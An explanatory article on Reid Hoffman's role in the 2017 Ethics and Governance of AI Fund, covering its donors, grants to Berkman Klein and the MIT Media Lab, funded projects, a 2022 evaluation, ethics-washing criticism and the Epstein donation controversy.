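# Reid Hoffman's funding of AI ethics and governance research

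## Who paid for the 2017 AI ethics fund and how it was run

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist who co-founded the professional networking site LinkedIn. Since 2017 he has also funded university research on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people and what rules and institutions might keep it in check. In January 2017 he committed $10 million to the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund (the Fund), which pooled money from several donors. By 2022 the Fund had granted about $23 million, most of it to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and the MIT Media Lab. Hoffman later chaired the advisory council of Stanford University's AI institute, which has a research grant programme named after him.

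Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn in 2003 and joined the venture capital firm Greylock in 2009, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Reid Hoffman*. He was LinkedIn's executive chairman until Microsoft completed its $26 billion purchase of the company in December 2016, as GeekWire noted when the Fund opened a month later. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and served on it throughout the years in which the Fund made its grants. He is still on the board in early December 2026, but his term ends at the annual meeting, which is on 8 December according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026). He told the company in June that he would not stand for re-election, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026).

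### The field in 2016 and the donors' reasons

AI ethics had few institutions in 2016, but events that year drew attention to it. The news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of racial bias in risk scores used in American criminal justice. A driver died in the first fatal crash of a car on autopilot, and misinformation spread on social media around the Brexit vote and the US presidential election. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who assessed the Fund in 2022 for the research firm Caribou Digital, describe these events as the background to its creation. One funder, Martin Tisné of the philanthropic organisation Luminate, described to them "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all".

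Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had already founded the Partnership on AI, a body to study and recommend AI practices, in September 2016. The Knight Foundation, one of the fund's donors, also acknowledged the work of the White House and the research groups Data & Society and AI Now in its *AI Fund FAQ*. It argued that there was room for another effort because a fund based at two universities could bring together voices that "industry-driven" efforts might not.

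At the launch, Hoffman spoke of "an urgency to ensure that AI benefits society and minimizes harm". He worried that AI could influence decisions in health care, criminal justice and the economy while the data and code behind them stayed largely unseen. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, wanted people to consider ethics and accountability from the earliest stages of design. Both statements appeared in a press release published on 10 January by Omidyar's philanthropic investment firm, Omidyar Network (2017). Neither man called for new laws, but the release listed questions the Fund might take up, including what controls would limit AI's harm to society and how engineers and entrepreneurs could keep their ability to "innovate, create and profit".

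### The donors and their sums

Hoffman and Omidyar Network each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts, committed $5 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Jim Pallotta, founder of the investment firm Raptor Group, committed $1 million each. The fund therefore launched with $27 million in commitments, 37% of it from Hoffman.

Etulain and colleagues give a lower total, $26 million, and do not list Pallotta among the donors. They credit the Omidyar money to Luminate, which belongs to the same group of organisations. The difference between the totals equals Pallotta's pledge. The Fund still named him in its July 2017 announcement, but by September 2018 it named only the other four donors. Perhaps he never paid the pledge, but no source confirms this. The launch release also predicted that the Fund would grow as more donors joined,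 but none did.

### How the money reached grantees

Donors paid The Miami Foundation, a charity that served as the Fund's fiscal sponsor, meaning that it held and paid out money for the Fund, which had no legal entity of its own. The Knight Foundation had used the charity for this kind of administration before. The Hewlett Foundation's *The Miami Foundation*, a grant entry of 7 August 2017, records a $1,000,000 payment to the charity for the Fund.

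At the launch, the donors planned to choose grantees through a governing board formed with the Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab, which they called the Fund's anchor institutions. MIT News said the board would be small and made up of leaders from each foundation and institution, with a group of expert advisers to follow. The Knight Foundation named eight "principals" of the Fund. Three were donors or ran a donor foundation: Hoffman, Omidyar and Knight's president, Alberto Ibargüen. Four came from the anchor institutions: Joi Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi of the Media Lab, and Urs Gasser and Jonathan Zittrain of Berkman Klein. The eighth, Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, came from outside both groups.

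The Fund made its first grants on 10 July 2017, giving $5.9 million to the anchor institutions and $1.7 million to seven other organisations (Omidyar Network, 2017). These grants were nearly a third of all the money it ever granted, and it committed them before it had a steering committee or, apparently, a director.

The steering committee dates from October 2017 and had 18 members, six of them with a vote. It advised on procedure and on the choice of grantees. It hired Tim Hwang as director to coordinate the selection of projects with the two anchor institutions and to oversee all grants. Hwang had been Google's global public policy lead on AI, according to *Tim Hwang*, a profile from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where he later worked. Etulain and colleagues quote the phrase "Silicon Valley mindset" for what the founders wanted, which was quick decisions and no overly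 formal selection process.

The Fund's two largest recipients helped choose the other grantees. The Berkman Klein Center's account of the Fund, *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative*, acknowledges the centre's "key strategic and advisory role". There was a practical case for this, since the two centres knew the field and the donors wanted speed. But the pool was finite, and any money given to outside groups was unavailable to the two centres. Both therefore had a stake in how the money was divided, whatever the merits of the projects.

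### Three channels for grants

The Fund gave money in three ways: annual grants to the anchor institutions, "network grants" to organisations that Hwang or the anchors already knew, and one open competition called the AI and the News Open Challenge. The sums below come from the evaluation by Etulain and colleagues.

| Channel | Awards | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor grants: Berkman Klein Center | 3 | $8,314,773 | 35.6% |
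| Anchor grants: MIT Media Lab | 2 | $6,167,663 | 26.4% |
| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | 34.7% |
| AI and the News Open Challenge | 7 | $750,000 | 3.2% |
| Total | 41 | $23,325,884 | 100% (rounded) |

The anchor institutions together received $14,482,436, or 62%. Berkman Klein had funding for three years, from 2017 to 2019, and the Media Lab for two. The average anchor grant was almost $2.9 million, about ten times the average network grant.

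Five other Harvard programmes received about $1.3 million of the network money between them. The largest share, $700,000, went to the Shorenstein Center, a media and politics research centre. Including the anchor grants, Harvard and MIT received roughly two thirds of the total. The Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong, which Berkman Klein had incubated, received $100,000.

Hwang's own contacts overlapped with the grantees too. A biography in the Oxford Internet Institute's *IRL Podcast* (2018) lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Mozilla Foundation among the organisations he had worked with. The Fund gave them $235,000 and $250,000 respectively. The network channel existed to use connections like these, so organisations without them had little chance of being considered, though the connections do not show that either grant was a poor one.

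In their evaluation, Etulain and colleagues list $400,000 under Hwang's own name for COGSEC, a 2021 online conference on disinformation, and the same amount under the University of Texas at Austin for the same event. If both amounts are counted in full, the individual grants add up to about $340,000 more than the evaluation's total, so at least one figure is probably wrong. It is also unclear whether Hwang was still director when the Fund made this grant.

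### The AI and the News Open Challenge

The Fund held an open call in 2018, although the Knight Foundation had written in early 2017 that the Fund had no plans for one. By then the Fund was using the name Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, and it invited anyone to apply between 12 September and 14 October. Proposals had to address one of four problems: how platforms use AI to shape the flow of news, how to stop people from using AI to spread disinformation, how to help journalists cover AI, and how to design better platforms. The Fund expected to give each winner between $75,000 and $200,000 for a year's work, and it preferred pilot projects that would not otherwise happen.

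More than 500 applications arrived, half of them from outside the United States, according to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *Meet the 66 finalists in the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2018). Outside reviewers helped to narrow them to 66. In March 2019 the Fund announced seven winners, a success rate of about 1.4%:

- Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation ($75,000)
- the journalism school of the City University of New York ($100,000)
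- Legal Robot, a company that analyses contracts ($100,000)
- Rochester Institute of Technology ($100,000)
- Tattle Civic Technologies, which builds fact-checking tools for India ($100,000)
- the *Seattle Times* ($125,000)
- MuckRock, a public records organisation ($150,000)

The reviewers came from newsrooms, universities and technology companies, including Google, Apple, Microsoft and DeepMind. The final list, in the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge*, also includes a reviewer from the *Seattle Times*, which had itself applied. The Fund did not publish who read which application, so outsiders cannot tell whether she helped assess her own newspaper's bid.

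The challenge was by far the Fund's most open activity, and it was small. Its seven winners received a total of $750,000, the same amount that The Markup, a news start-up that investigates technology, received through a single network grant.

### How much of the money was Hoffman's

Because the donors pooled their money, no grant belongs to any one of them. A pro rata calculation at least gives a sense of scale. Suppose that the Fund spent each donor's money in proportion to what that donor gave. Hoffman supplied $10 million of the $26 million raised, or 38.5%. On that assumption:

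- of the $23.3 million granted, about $9.0 million was his
- of Berkman Klein's $8.3 million, about $3.2 million was his
- of the Media Lab's $6.2 million, about $2.4 million was his
- of the network grants, about $3.1 million was his, and of the Open Challenge, about $0.3 million

If Pallotta did pay, the pool was $27 million and Hoffman's part of the grants falls to about $8.6 million.

These figures are each donor's share of the pool. They don't show which donor's money paid for which grant, because the donations went into a common account. The donors also paid at different times, and Hewlett awarded its $1 million four weeks after the Fund had announced its first grants. The $26 million pool is about $2.7 million more than the grants. Running costs, such as the director's pay and the evaluation, probably account for some of the difference.

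There is little public evidence of how far Hoffman influenced the choice of grantees. He was one of the Fund's eight principals, and according to the launch release, the donors would have seats on the board that was to distribute awards. Etulain and colleagues do not name the steering committee's members, so it is not known whether he or someone acting for him held one of its six votes. No known public record shows Hoffman proposing, backing or blocking a particular grant. Because no minutes or votes were published, the lack of such a record is only weak evidence that he stayed out of the decisions.

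## What the fund paid for and what came of it

The Fund's first grants, in July 2017, covered media and information quality, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. Most of the money went to the anchor institutions, and seven outside organisations shared the rest. According to Omidyar Network, two of the grants concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, a European Union privacy law due to take effect in 2018. Access Now, a digital rights group, was to help regulators write guidelines for it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was to study how people can understand a machine's decisions.

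AI Now, a research group in New York, planned work on bias and health care, and Data & Society planned to study the human labour hidden inside automated systems. ITS Rio and the Digital Asia Hub were to widen the debate to Latin America and Asia. The last of the seven grants funded a conference run by FAT ML, a group of researchers working on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning.

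Four of the projects the Fund supported are documented well enough to trace from funding to result. Two were at the anchor institutions and two at outside organisations.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should kill when it could not save everyone. Researchers at the Media Lab launched it in June 2016, seven months before the Fund existed, so the Fund supported only the project's later stages. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reported 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Four of its eight authors acknowledged support from the Fund.

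Visitors saw accidents in sets of 13. For each accident, they chose between two outcomes. Usually one group of characters would die if the car stayed on course and another if it swerved. The software randomly varied nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each factor averaged over all the others. The probability that visitors spared young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared old ones. This was one of the three largest effects, along with the preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

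The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in a cluster of mostly Latin American ones. The visitors were volunteers who had found the site themselves, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want.

The project's best-known claim to influence is on the rules for automated driving that a German government ethics commission issued in 2017. According to a Media Lab progress report cited by Etulain and colleagues, a member of the commission called the Moral Machine research important to the drafting. The rules came out a year before the *Nature* paper, so any influence must have come from earlier results or from direct contact. The rules only partly match the public's preferences. They put human life above animal life, as most visitors did, but prohibit any distinction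 by personal features such as age.

The main objection to the experiment is that visitors could not ask for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar choices to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose one group over the other, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equality did so. In a follow-up study, Bigman and Gray reworded the equal-treatment option to mention killing, and large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status.

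The Moral Machine team replied that the wording of an equality option affects how many people choose it, because to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds better than to kill them indiscriminately. The team also released new data, which Fleischfresser summarises in *How morally egalitarian are we?* After their 13 decisions, some visitors had used sliders to state how much each factor should matter, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. These visitors favoured equality on sex, fitness and social status, as Bigman and Gray had found, but still preferred to save the young, the law-abiding, humans and the greater number.

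The sliders started at positions that reflected each visitor's earlier forced choices, which may have pulled the answers towards inequality. Even so, the two teams now largely agree on sex, fitness and status, and the original paper's results on those factors are a poor guide to what people want from cars. The teams still disagree about age.

### Pretrial risk assessment

A pretrial risk assessment is a statistical score that helps a judge decide whether to jail an accused person before trial. By 2017 the debate about these scores was mostly about accuracy and racial bias. In *Interventions over Predictions* (2017), Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues argued that the debate had left out the more basic question of what the scores were for.

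Most of the tools rely on regression, which finds factors associated with later arrests whether or not they cause them. This is enough for a forecast, but it can mislead a court that wants to lower the risk. In an example Barabas and colleagues take from other researchers, heavy policing of a neighbourhood causes both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts arrest, but a programme to reduce resentment would not reduce arrests. More complex machine learning has the same problem.

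A forecast also gives a judge little to act on except detention, and detention can itself lead to crime by weakening family ties and job prospects. Barabas and colleagues therefore wanted courts to use data to find out which measures lower risk, ideally through randomised trials. They cite a Philadelphia trial in which light supervision of low-risk offenders worked better than intensive supervision. Courts could use machine learning to help choose which measures to test.

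This argument is most persuasive for sentencing and probation, where courts choose between treatments. Before trial, a judge has to estimate whether the accused will return to court, even if the judge knows what causes crime. Barabas and colleagues answer that release decisions are interventions too, since the judge also sets conditions. But they did not build or test the kind of tool they recommend.

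In October 2017 the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill requiring courts to adopt a pretrial risk assessment tool, which gave the anchor institutions a chance to apply these ideas. Eleven Harvard and MIT researchers responded on 9 November with *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017). They signed as individuals, but three of them, Joi Ito, Urs Gasser and Jonathan Zittrain, were also principals of the Fund.

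The letter was not a call for a ban. Its signatories accepted that such tools "may have a place" in criminal justice and might sometimes improve on current practice. They wanted the state to study the matter before requiring a tool, and they made detailed requests:

- criteria for fairness, and rules for data that can stand in for race or class
- regular checks of each tool's predictions against what defendants went on to do
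- separate scores for separate risks, since a defendant who may miss a hearing because of mental illness is not the same as one who may commit a violent crime
- purchasing rules that would stop private vendors from keeping their methods secret

A second letter followed in February 2018, while legislators were reconciling the Senate and House bills, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators re* (2018). This time Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues said outright that the state should not mandate the tools (*Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*).

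The law that passed that April set up a Massachusetts commission to study bail, including the use of risk assessment. Its *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* (2019) advised against using the tools "at this time". Some of the commission's reasons, such as biased arrest data and secret algorithms, overlapped with those in the letters. But it also relied on court figures that the first letter had not mentioned. Judges were jailing only about 9% of defendants before trial, and 86% of those released attended all their hearings, so the state had little to gain from a tool.

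Both anchor institutions told the Fund that legislators had changed the bill in line with their recommendations. The timing fits their account, and this is the clearest policy result of the anchors' own work. But others also pressed for caution. The Fund itself worked on the bill with the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), according to the Fund's news posts on the AI Initiative website.

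Some of the researchers later criticized the tools more strongly. In July 2019 Zittrain and 26 others signed a statement that the tools had "serious technical flaws" and did not accurately measure the risks that judges must consider (Berkman Klein Center, *Technical flaws pretrial risk assessments raise grave concerns*, 2019). Other specialists, including Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin, disagree. Their *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* said there was no evidence that the tools made bias worse, and that it was a mistake to dismiss them just for being imperfect when they might improve on judges' current decisions.

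### Face surveillance in Massachusetts

The ACLU of Massachusetts received $500,000, mainly for Press Pause on Face Surveillance, a campaign to stop government agencies from using software that identifies people by their faces. Staff filed public records requests and a lawsuit to find out how agencies used the technology, organised a week of action with students, and testified for a bill to suspend government use across the state.

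Etulain and colleagues credit the campaign with contributing to eight local bans in Massachusetts cities and towns, but the ACLU counted seven in its survey answer, which they quote without explaining the difference. The state legislature did not pass a general ban but commissioned a study of whether the law should be stricter. In October 2021 Boston's city council voted unanimously to bring surveillance technology under its oversight.

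The ACLU used the grant to hire a policy counsel, Emiliano Falcon-Morano, who gave it the technical and legal capacity to campaign in several places at once. This specific use of the money makes the Fund's contribution more believable than in cases where a grantee only noticed that a policy had changed. But it is impossible to say how many of the bans would have passed without him, since the ACLU was already an established organisation and local councils made the decisions.

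### A fairness test that Amazon adopted

The Oxford Internet Institute received $365,000 for a research programme on the governance of new technologies. One of the programme's papers, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, deals with the gap between European discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and the fixed formulas programmers use to test for bias. It proposes a statistic that could give courts and companies a common starting point while leaving the final judgement to people.

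The statistic builds on a simpler one, *demographic disparity*, which is a group's share of the people rejected minus its share of the people accepted:

Disparity = (group members rejected ÷ everyone rejected) − (group members accepted ÷ everyone accepted)

A positive result means the group makes up a larger share of the rejections than of the acceptances. *Conditional demographic disparity* repeats the calculation within subgroups, such as a company's departments, and averages the results, weighted by subgroup size.

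The two can give very different results. Suppose a company has two departments with 100 applicants each. Department A accepts half of its applicants and department B accepts a fifth, and each treats men and women alike. Most of the women apply to B.

| | Women accepted | Women rejected | Men accepted | Men rejected | Disparity for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 |
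| Department B | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 |
| Whole company | 26 | 74 | 44 | 56 | 0.57 − 0.37 = 0.20 |

Across the company, women are 57% of those rejected and 37% of those accepted, a disparity of about 0.20. Within each department the disparity is 0, so the conditional figure is also 0, and the overall gap comes entirely from which departments women applied to.

That does not prove the company is fair. If its recruiters had steered women towards department B, the conditional figure would hide the discrimination. Someone has to decide which subgroups are legitimate, because the formula doesn't determine this.

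Amazon built the test into SageMaker Clarify, a product that lets its cloud computing customers check their AI systems for bias, and credited the Oxford paper in a 2021 article. Etulain and colleagues report that the bank HSBC also adopted insights from the research. Amazon's article is unusually good evidence because it comes from the company that used the research rather than from the grantee. It shows that customers could run the test, but not how many did or whether any changed a system as a result.

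### A conference, a newsroom and a research centre

Three other grants helped young organisations grow. One of them gave Cornell University $166,714 for FAT ML, which had been a small workshop attached to larger machine learning events. With the Fund's money it became an independent conference, and Barabas and colleagues presented *Interventions over Predictions* there in February 2018. The conference later joined the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and took the name ACM FAccT. One organiser told Etulain and colleagues that the conference had helped make AI ethics a legitimate subject in technical fields that had not taken it seriously.

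The Markup used its $750,000 to hire staff and seek more funding. By the end of its grant in 2019, it had raised $25 million. The Fund's grant equaled only 3% of that amount, though early money can matter more than its size suggests. The Markup published hundreds of articles between its launch in 2020 and the evaluation in 2022.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how societies should manage advanced AI, received $250,000, about 1% of the Fund's spending. The Centre published several papers on what AI experts believed and predicted. The grant also paid for a survey of public opinion, which was still unpublished in 2022.

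### What the 2022 evaluation found

The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital in August 2021 to assess the whole programme. Etulain and colleagues read more than 200 documents, most of them from grantees. They interviewed 30 of the 37 people they approached and sent a survey to 37 grantees, of whom 8 replied. The Fund had never written down how its grants were supposed to bring about change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct this afterwards and judge the results against it.

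The evaluators found that grantees had produced more than 250 publications and developed or improved 21 AI products. In a random sample of 45 academic papers, citations ranged from 0 to 985 per paper. About a third had at least 100 citations, and almost as many had five or fewer.

Ten of the 39 grantees linked a specific change in policy or business practice to their work. Seven grantees, who had received $1.4 million, or 6% of the money, reported nothing beyond their papers or prototypes.

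Academic institutions received 80% of the funding, and advocacy groups about 5%. The evaluators thought the Fund could have done more for diversity, and counted six grantees outside the United States, or 15% of all grantees. This looks like an undercount, because their list of grants includes at least nine organisations with a base abroad, including the University of Regina in Canada, which is missing from their breakdown by region. But those nine together received only about $1.9 million, or 8% of the funding, so the criticism holds.

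The Fund did less well at building a community. Berkman Klein and the Media Lab had promised to bring the field together under "a common roof", and they ran some joint projects, including a fellowship programme called Assembly. But the evaluators found no sustained collaboration between the two and no official effort to connect the Fund's other grantees. Their interviewees disagreed about whether an AI ethics community existed.

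### How far to trust the findings

Most of the evidence came from people the Fund had paid. Of the 30 interviews, 28 were with grantees or the anchor institutions. Grantees have good reason to present their work to a funder as a success, and some of their claims had little support. The Mozilla Foundation listed Twitter's ban on political advertising among the changes linked to its fellows, but acknowledged that direct attribution was difficult. The Media Lab took a Facebook post explaining the news feed as a sign that the company had noticed one of the Lab's projects.

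The figure of one in four probably also misses some cases, because technology companies rarely say whose research they have used, and some grantees had signed agreements that stopped them from talking about it. The figure could therefore be too high or too low.

The evaluation also had no comparison group, so it could not show what would have happened without the Fund. Interest in AI ethics was growing quickly after 2016, and other donors might have paid for some of the same projects. The Fund turned down 59 of the 66 finalists in its Open Challenge, and a follow-up of those 59 could have shown whether the seven winners achieved more than similar applicants. That comparison would have covered only 3% of the Fund's spending.

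It is hard to say which kinds of grant worked best. The ACLU and the Oxford Internet Institute together received less than 4% of the money and produced two of the most concrete results. But the anchor institutions did more work such as books and training courses, whose slow influence is much harder to trace to a grant than a local ban or a software feature.

Etulain and colleagues recommended that future funders survey the field before choosing grantees, and said they could cap the number of grants to any one type of organisation or country. They also recommended that funders define the community they want to build, and agree at the start on how they expect to cause change and how they will measure it.

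## Did money from technology investors shape the research?

The best-known accusation against the Fund came from Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the Media Lab, one of the Fund's anchor institutions. Ochigame worked in Joi Ito's AI ethics group there for 14 months and left in August 2019. That December, in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Ochigame argued that academic work on AI ethics had become part of a campaign by technology companies to avoid legal limits on their products. Ochigame disclosed that Pierre Omidyar, whose firm had pledged as much to the Fund as Hoffman had, also funded The Intercept.

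### Ochigame's argument

Ochigame starts from three ways a government can treat a technology:

- It can pass no law, and leave companies to follow voluntary principles.
- It can require technical adjustments that do little harm to profits, such as tests for bias.
- It can restrict or ban the technology.

Ochigame argues that technology companies are content with no law or a mild one but oppose restrictive ones. Large firms may prefer a mild law to none, because they can pay for the specialists needed to comply more easily than smaller firms can. Most well-funded research on "ethical AI" also recommends voluntary or moderate changes, so funding it works as lobbying, whatever the researchers intend.

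Face recognition is the clearest example. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville passed bans on it. Microsoft meanwhile lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for weaker legislation that would require tests for bias.

Others were making similar charges, often of "ethics washing", in which companies promote voluntary ethics to avoid binding law. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger had warned that companies were funding academic research to create an illusion of action, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). Ochigame added an insider's account of how this might happen.

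### The Partnership on AI and California's bail bill

Ochigame's main example is S.B. 10, a California bill to abolish cash bail. The bill expanded the use of pretrial risk assessment tools and required the state's Judicial Council to address bias in them. In November 2018, Partnership on AI staff asked the group's academic members, including the Media Lab, to contribute to a joint statement to the council.

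Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft. Their research had led them to oppose the tools, but the draft set out "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", such as better data, training for users and later evaluation. One colleague wrote that the draft would "validate" risk assessment by presenting it as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another complained that the ACLU and MIT lent the Partnership legitimacy but had no power in it.

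The staff responded by adding that many experts thought nobody should be jailed on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considers this a "meek concession", and an easy one, since none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools. But that also weakens the example, because the companies had little direct profit to protect. They may have wanted a precedent for repairing algorithms rather than banning them, but Ochigame cites no document showing that they did.

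The Partnership published its report in April 2019. The report listed ten requirements for the tools, which the Partnership considered largely unmet. S.B. 10 never took effect because Californians voted it down in November 2020.

The researchers had urged Ito to leave the Partnership, and he privately shared some of their doubts. He told David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, that "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms such as bail risk scores. In January 2019 Ito met Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and founding co-chair of the Partnership. According to Ochigame, who was there, the two men discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing".

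The Media Lab remained a member anyway. According to Ochigame, it stayed because its ties to industry were too useful to give up, and because Ito was asking executives for money while criticising their businesses. Ito and Suleyman did not respond to requests for comment, so this part of the account comes from one side, though the message to Siegel is in Ito's own words.

### How well the argument fits the Fund

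Hoffman had a conflict of interest. He was paying for research into what rules technology companies should face while he had a duty, as a director, to Microsoft, which sold face recognition, had co-founded the Partnership and was lobbying on AI law. He was also an early backer of OpenAI. The Fund's director, Tim Hwang, came from Google, and the FAT ML conference, which the Fund supported with a grant, also took money from Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

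However, some of the grants went against Microsoft's position and are hard to see as a service to the industry. While the company was promoting bias tests for face recognition, the Fund paid the ACLU of Massachusetts to campaign for a halt to government use of the technology. It also supported researchers who argued against risk scores. Another grantee, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worked on a New York City law for overseeing surveillance technology and won two legal rulings against the use of AI to implicate or imprison people, according to Etulain and colleagues.

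The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation together received only $735,000, or about 3% of the Fund's grants. That small share does not establish that Ochigame's claim about "the majority of well-funded work" holds for the Fund. Ochigame offers no count, and the other 97% did not all favour mild regulation. Much of it, such as The Markup's journalism and the fact-checking tools, took no position on how strict the law should be.

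The three categories also fit some research badly. The Oxford Internet Institute's fairness test is a technical adjustment, but it also helps apply discrimination law, which companies must already follow.

Ochigame did not think the Fund's money constrained Ito. In the debate over leaving the Partnership, the researchers argued that tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individuals gave him enough freedom to leave. The Knight Foundation's support made them more confident of this, although Ochigame acknowledges that most of the money came from Omidyar and Hoffman. If they were right, Ito's hopes of future donations and his access to executives put more pressure on him than the Fund's existing donors did.

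### Topics, findings and use

The claim that money shaped the research can mean that donors chose the topics, that they changed the findings, or that companies used the findings for their own ends. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

Donors had some influence over topics, since they suggested questions at the launch and planned to help choose grantees. But Berkman Klein and the Media Lab wrote their own joint proposal in April 2017, and followed it in June with a memo to the Fund's principals, including Hoffman and Omidyar. Etulain and colleagues record that the two centres promised research, prototypes and direct effects on policy. It is not known whether the principals asked for changes. Researchers may also have avoided topics they expected donors to dislike, which would leave no record.

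There is no known evidence that a donor altered, delayed or suppressed a finding, and Ochigame does not allege that any did. Ito complained of watering down at the Partnership, not the Fund. Some researchers at the anchor institutions also became more critical of risk assessment between 2017 and 2019, which would be surprising if donors were softening their conclusions.

Companies did use the findings, and Amazon's adoption of the Oxford test is the best-documented case. Ochigame writes that the ethics initiatives Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM announced in 2018 were among a series of corporate projects that often cited research the Fund had helped support, but does not list the papers. The US Defense Department's innovation board also cited academics who had received money from the Fund when it recommended AI principles in 2019. Its recommendations avoided the word "fairness" and accepted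 that some military systems would be "permissibly" biased.

Researchers cannot control who cites them, and a company that tests its products for bias may simply be improving them. A company using the research to argue against a law would be better evidence of ethics washing. Ochigame gives no example of a company doing this with a paper the Fund had supported.

### Later criticism of AI ethics funding

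DataEthics' *Follow the Money*, an early response to Ochigame, accepted the argument and suggested that "buys" might be a better word than "manipulates" for what large technology companies did to universities. That description fits direct corporate grants better than it fits the Fund, whose money came from individuals and foundations.

Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted Ochigame's article in *Economies of Virtue*, a collection on who pays for AI ethics. They argue that the field depends financially on the organisations it is supposed to hold to account, but they put much of the blame on governments, which have cut public funding for universities and pushed researchers towards industry. They include themselves in the criticism. Their book began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from a largely publicly funded academy, and they admit that AI ethics was "eminently fundable".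 If they are right, replacing one donor with another would not solve the problem, because researchers would still have to choose subjects that attract money.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, whom Phan and colleagues cite, calls the backlash against ethics itself "ethics bashing". In her view, ethics is a way of thinking about how to make society more just, and companies' misuse of the word does not discredit it. This is a reasonable defence of the Fund's academic work, but it does not settle who should pay for that work.

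The conference that grew out of FAT ML took up this debate. By 2022 it had whole sessions on its own values, governance and sponsors, which included *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, a paper by Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft. Researchers in the field evidently thought corporate influence was a problem, but sponsorship had not stopped them from discussing it there.

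### Ito's resignation and the Epstein donations

Ito resigned from MIT on 7 September 2019 after press reports about the Media Lab's ties to Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution. MIT then commissioned the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate. The resulting *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) found that Epstein had given MIT $750,000 after his conviction, including $525,000 for the Media Lab. Three senior administrators knew of his record and approved donations to the Lab on condition that they stayed relatively small and unpublicised.

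No known source connects Epstein's money to the Fund. Braceras and colleagues give a purpose for each of his gifts to the Lab: $100,000 for Ito to spend at his discretion, $300,000 for research fellow Joscha Bach's work, and $125,000 for professor Neri Oxman. The discretionary gift dates from 2013, more than three years before the Fund existed. Epstein also put $1.25 million into two of Ito's private ventures.

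The US Justice Department released about three million more pages of documents in January 2026. The Tech's *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026) describes a trust that named MIT as a possible beneficiary and Epstein's contacts with several MIT academics, but no link to the Fund. In a statement that March, Ito (2026) said he regretted the concern his emails had caused and pointed to the earlier investigation.

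Hoffman was involved through fundraising for the Media Lab, where he sat on the advisory council. Braceras and colleagues record that he met Epstein on campus with Ito in July 2013, and that three years later Ito asked his advice on whether to let Epstein attend a conference. *Newly released emails and a Trump-ordered investigation* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Hoffman also went to a fundraising event on Epstein's island in 2014, at Ito's request, and invited Epstein to a dinner in 2015. Hoffman said Ito had assured him that MIT had vetted Epstein.

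In September 2019 Hoffman apologised, saying that by joining such fundraising "I helped to repair his reputation and perpetuate injustice". He also said he had last met Epstein in 2015. Business Today (2026) reported that he corrected this in February 2026, after finding calendar entries for at least five meetings in 2016 and one on 24 March 2018. Hoffman maintains that all the contact was about fundraising for the Lab. Bloomberg Government's *How Jeffrey Epstein Used Reid Hoffman to Court Big Tech's Elite* (2026) reports that the released documents suggest "a longer and more personal relationship".

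The Fund had been making grants for eight months by the time of the 2018 meeting. In March 2017, Epstein emailed Hoffman to propose a huge charity to replace federal spending that President Trump wanted to cut. The email mentioned the arts, climate science and space, but not AI. The released emails do not show whether Hoffman replied.

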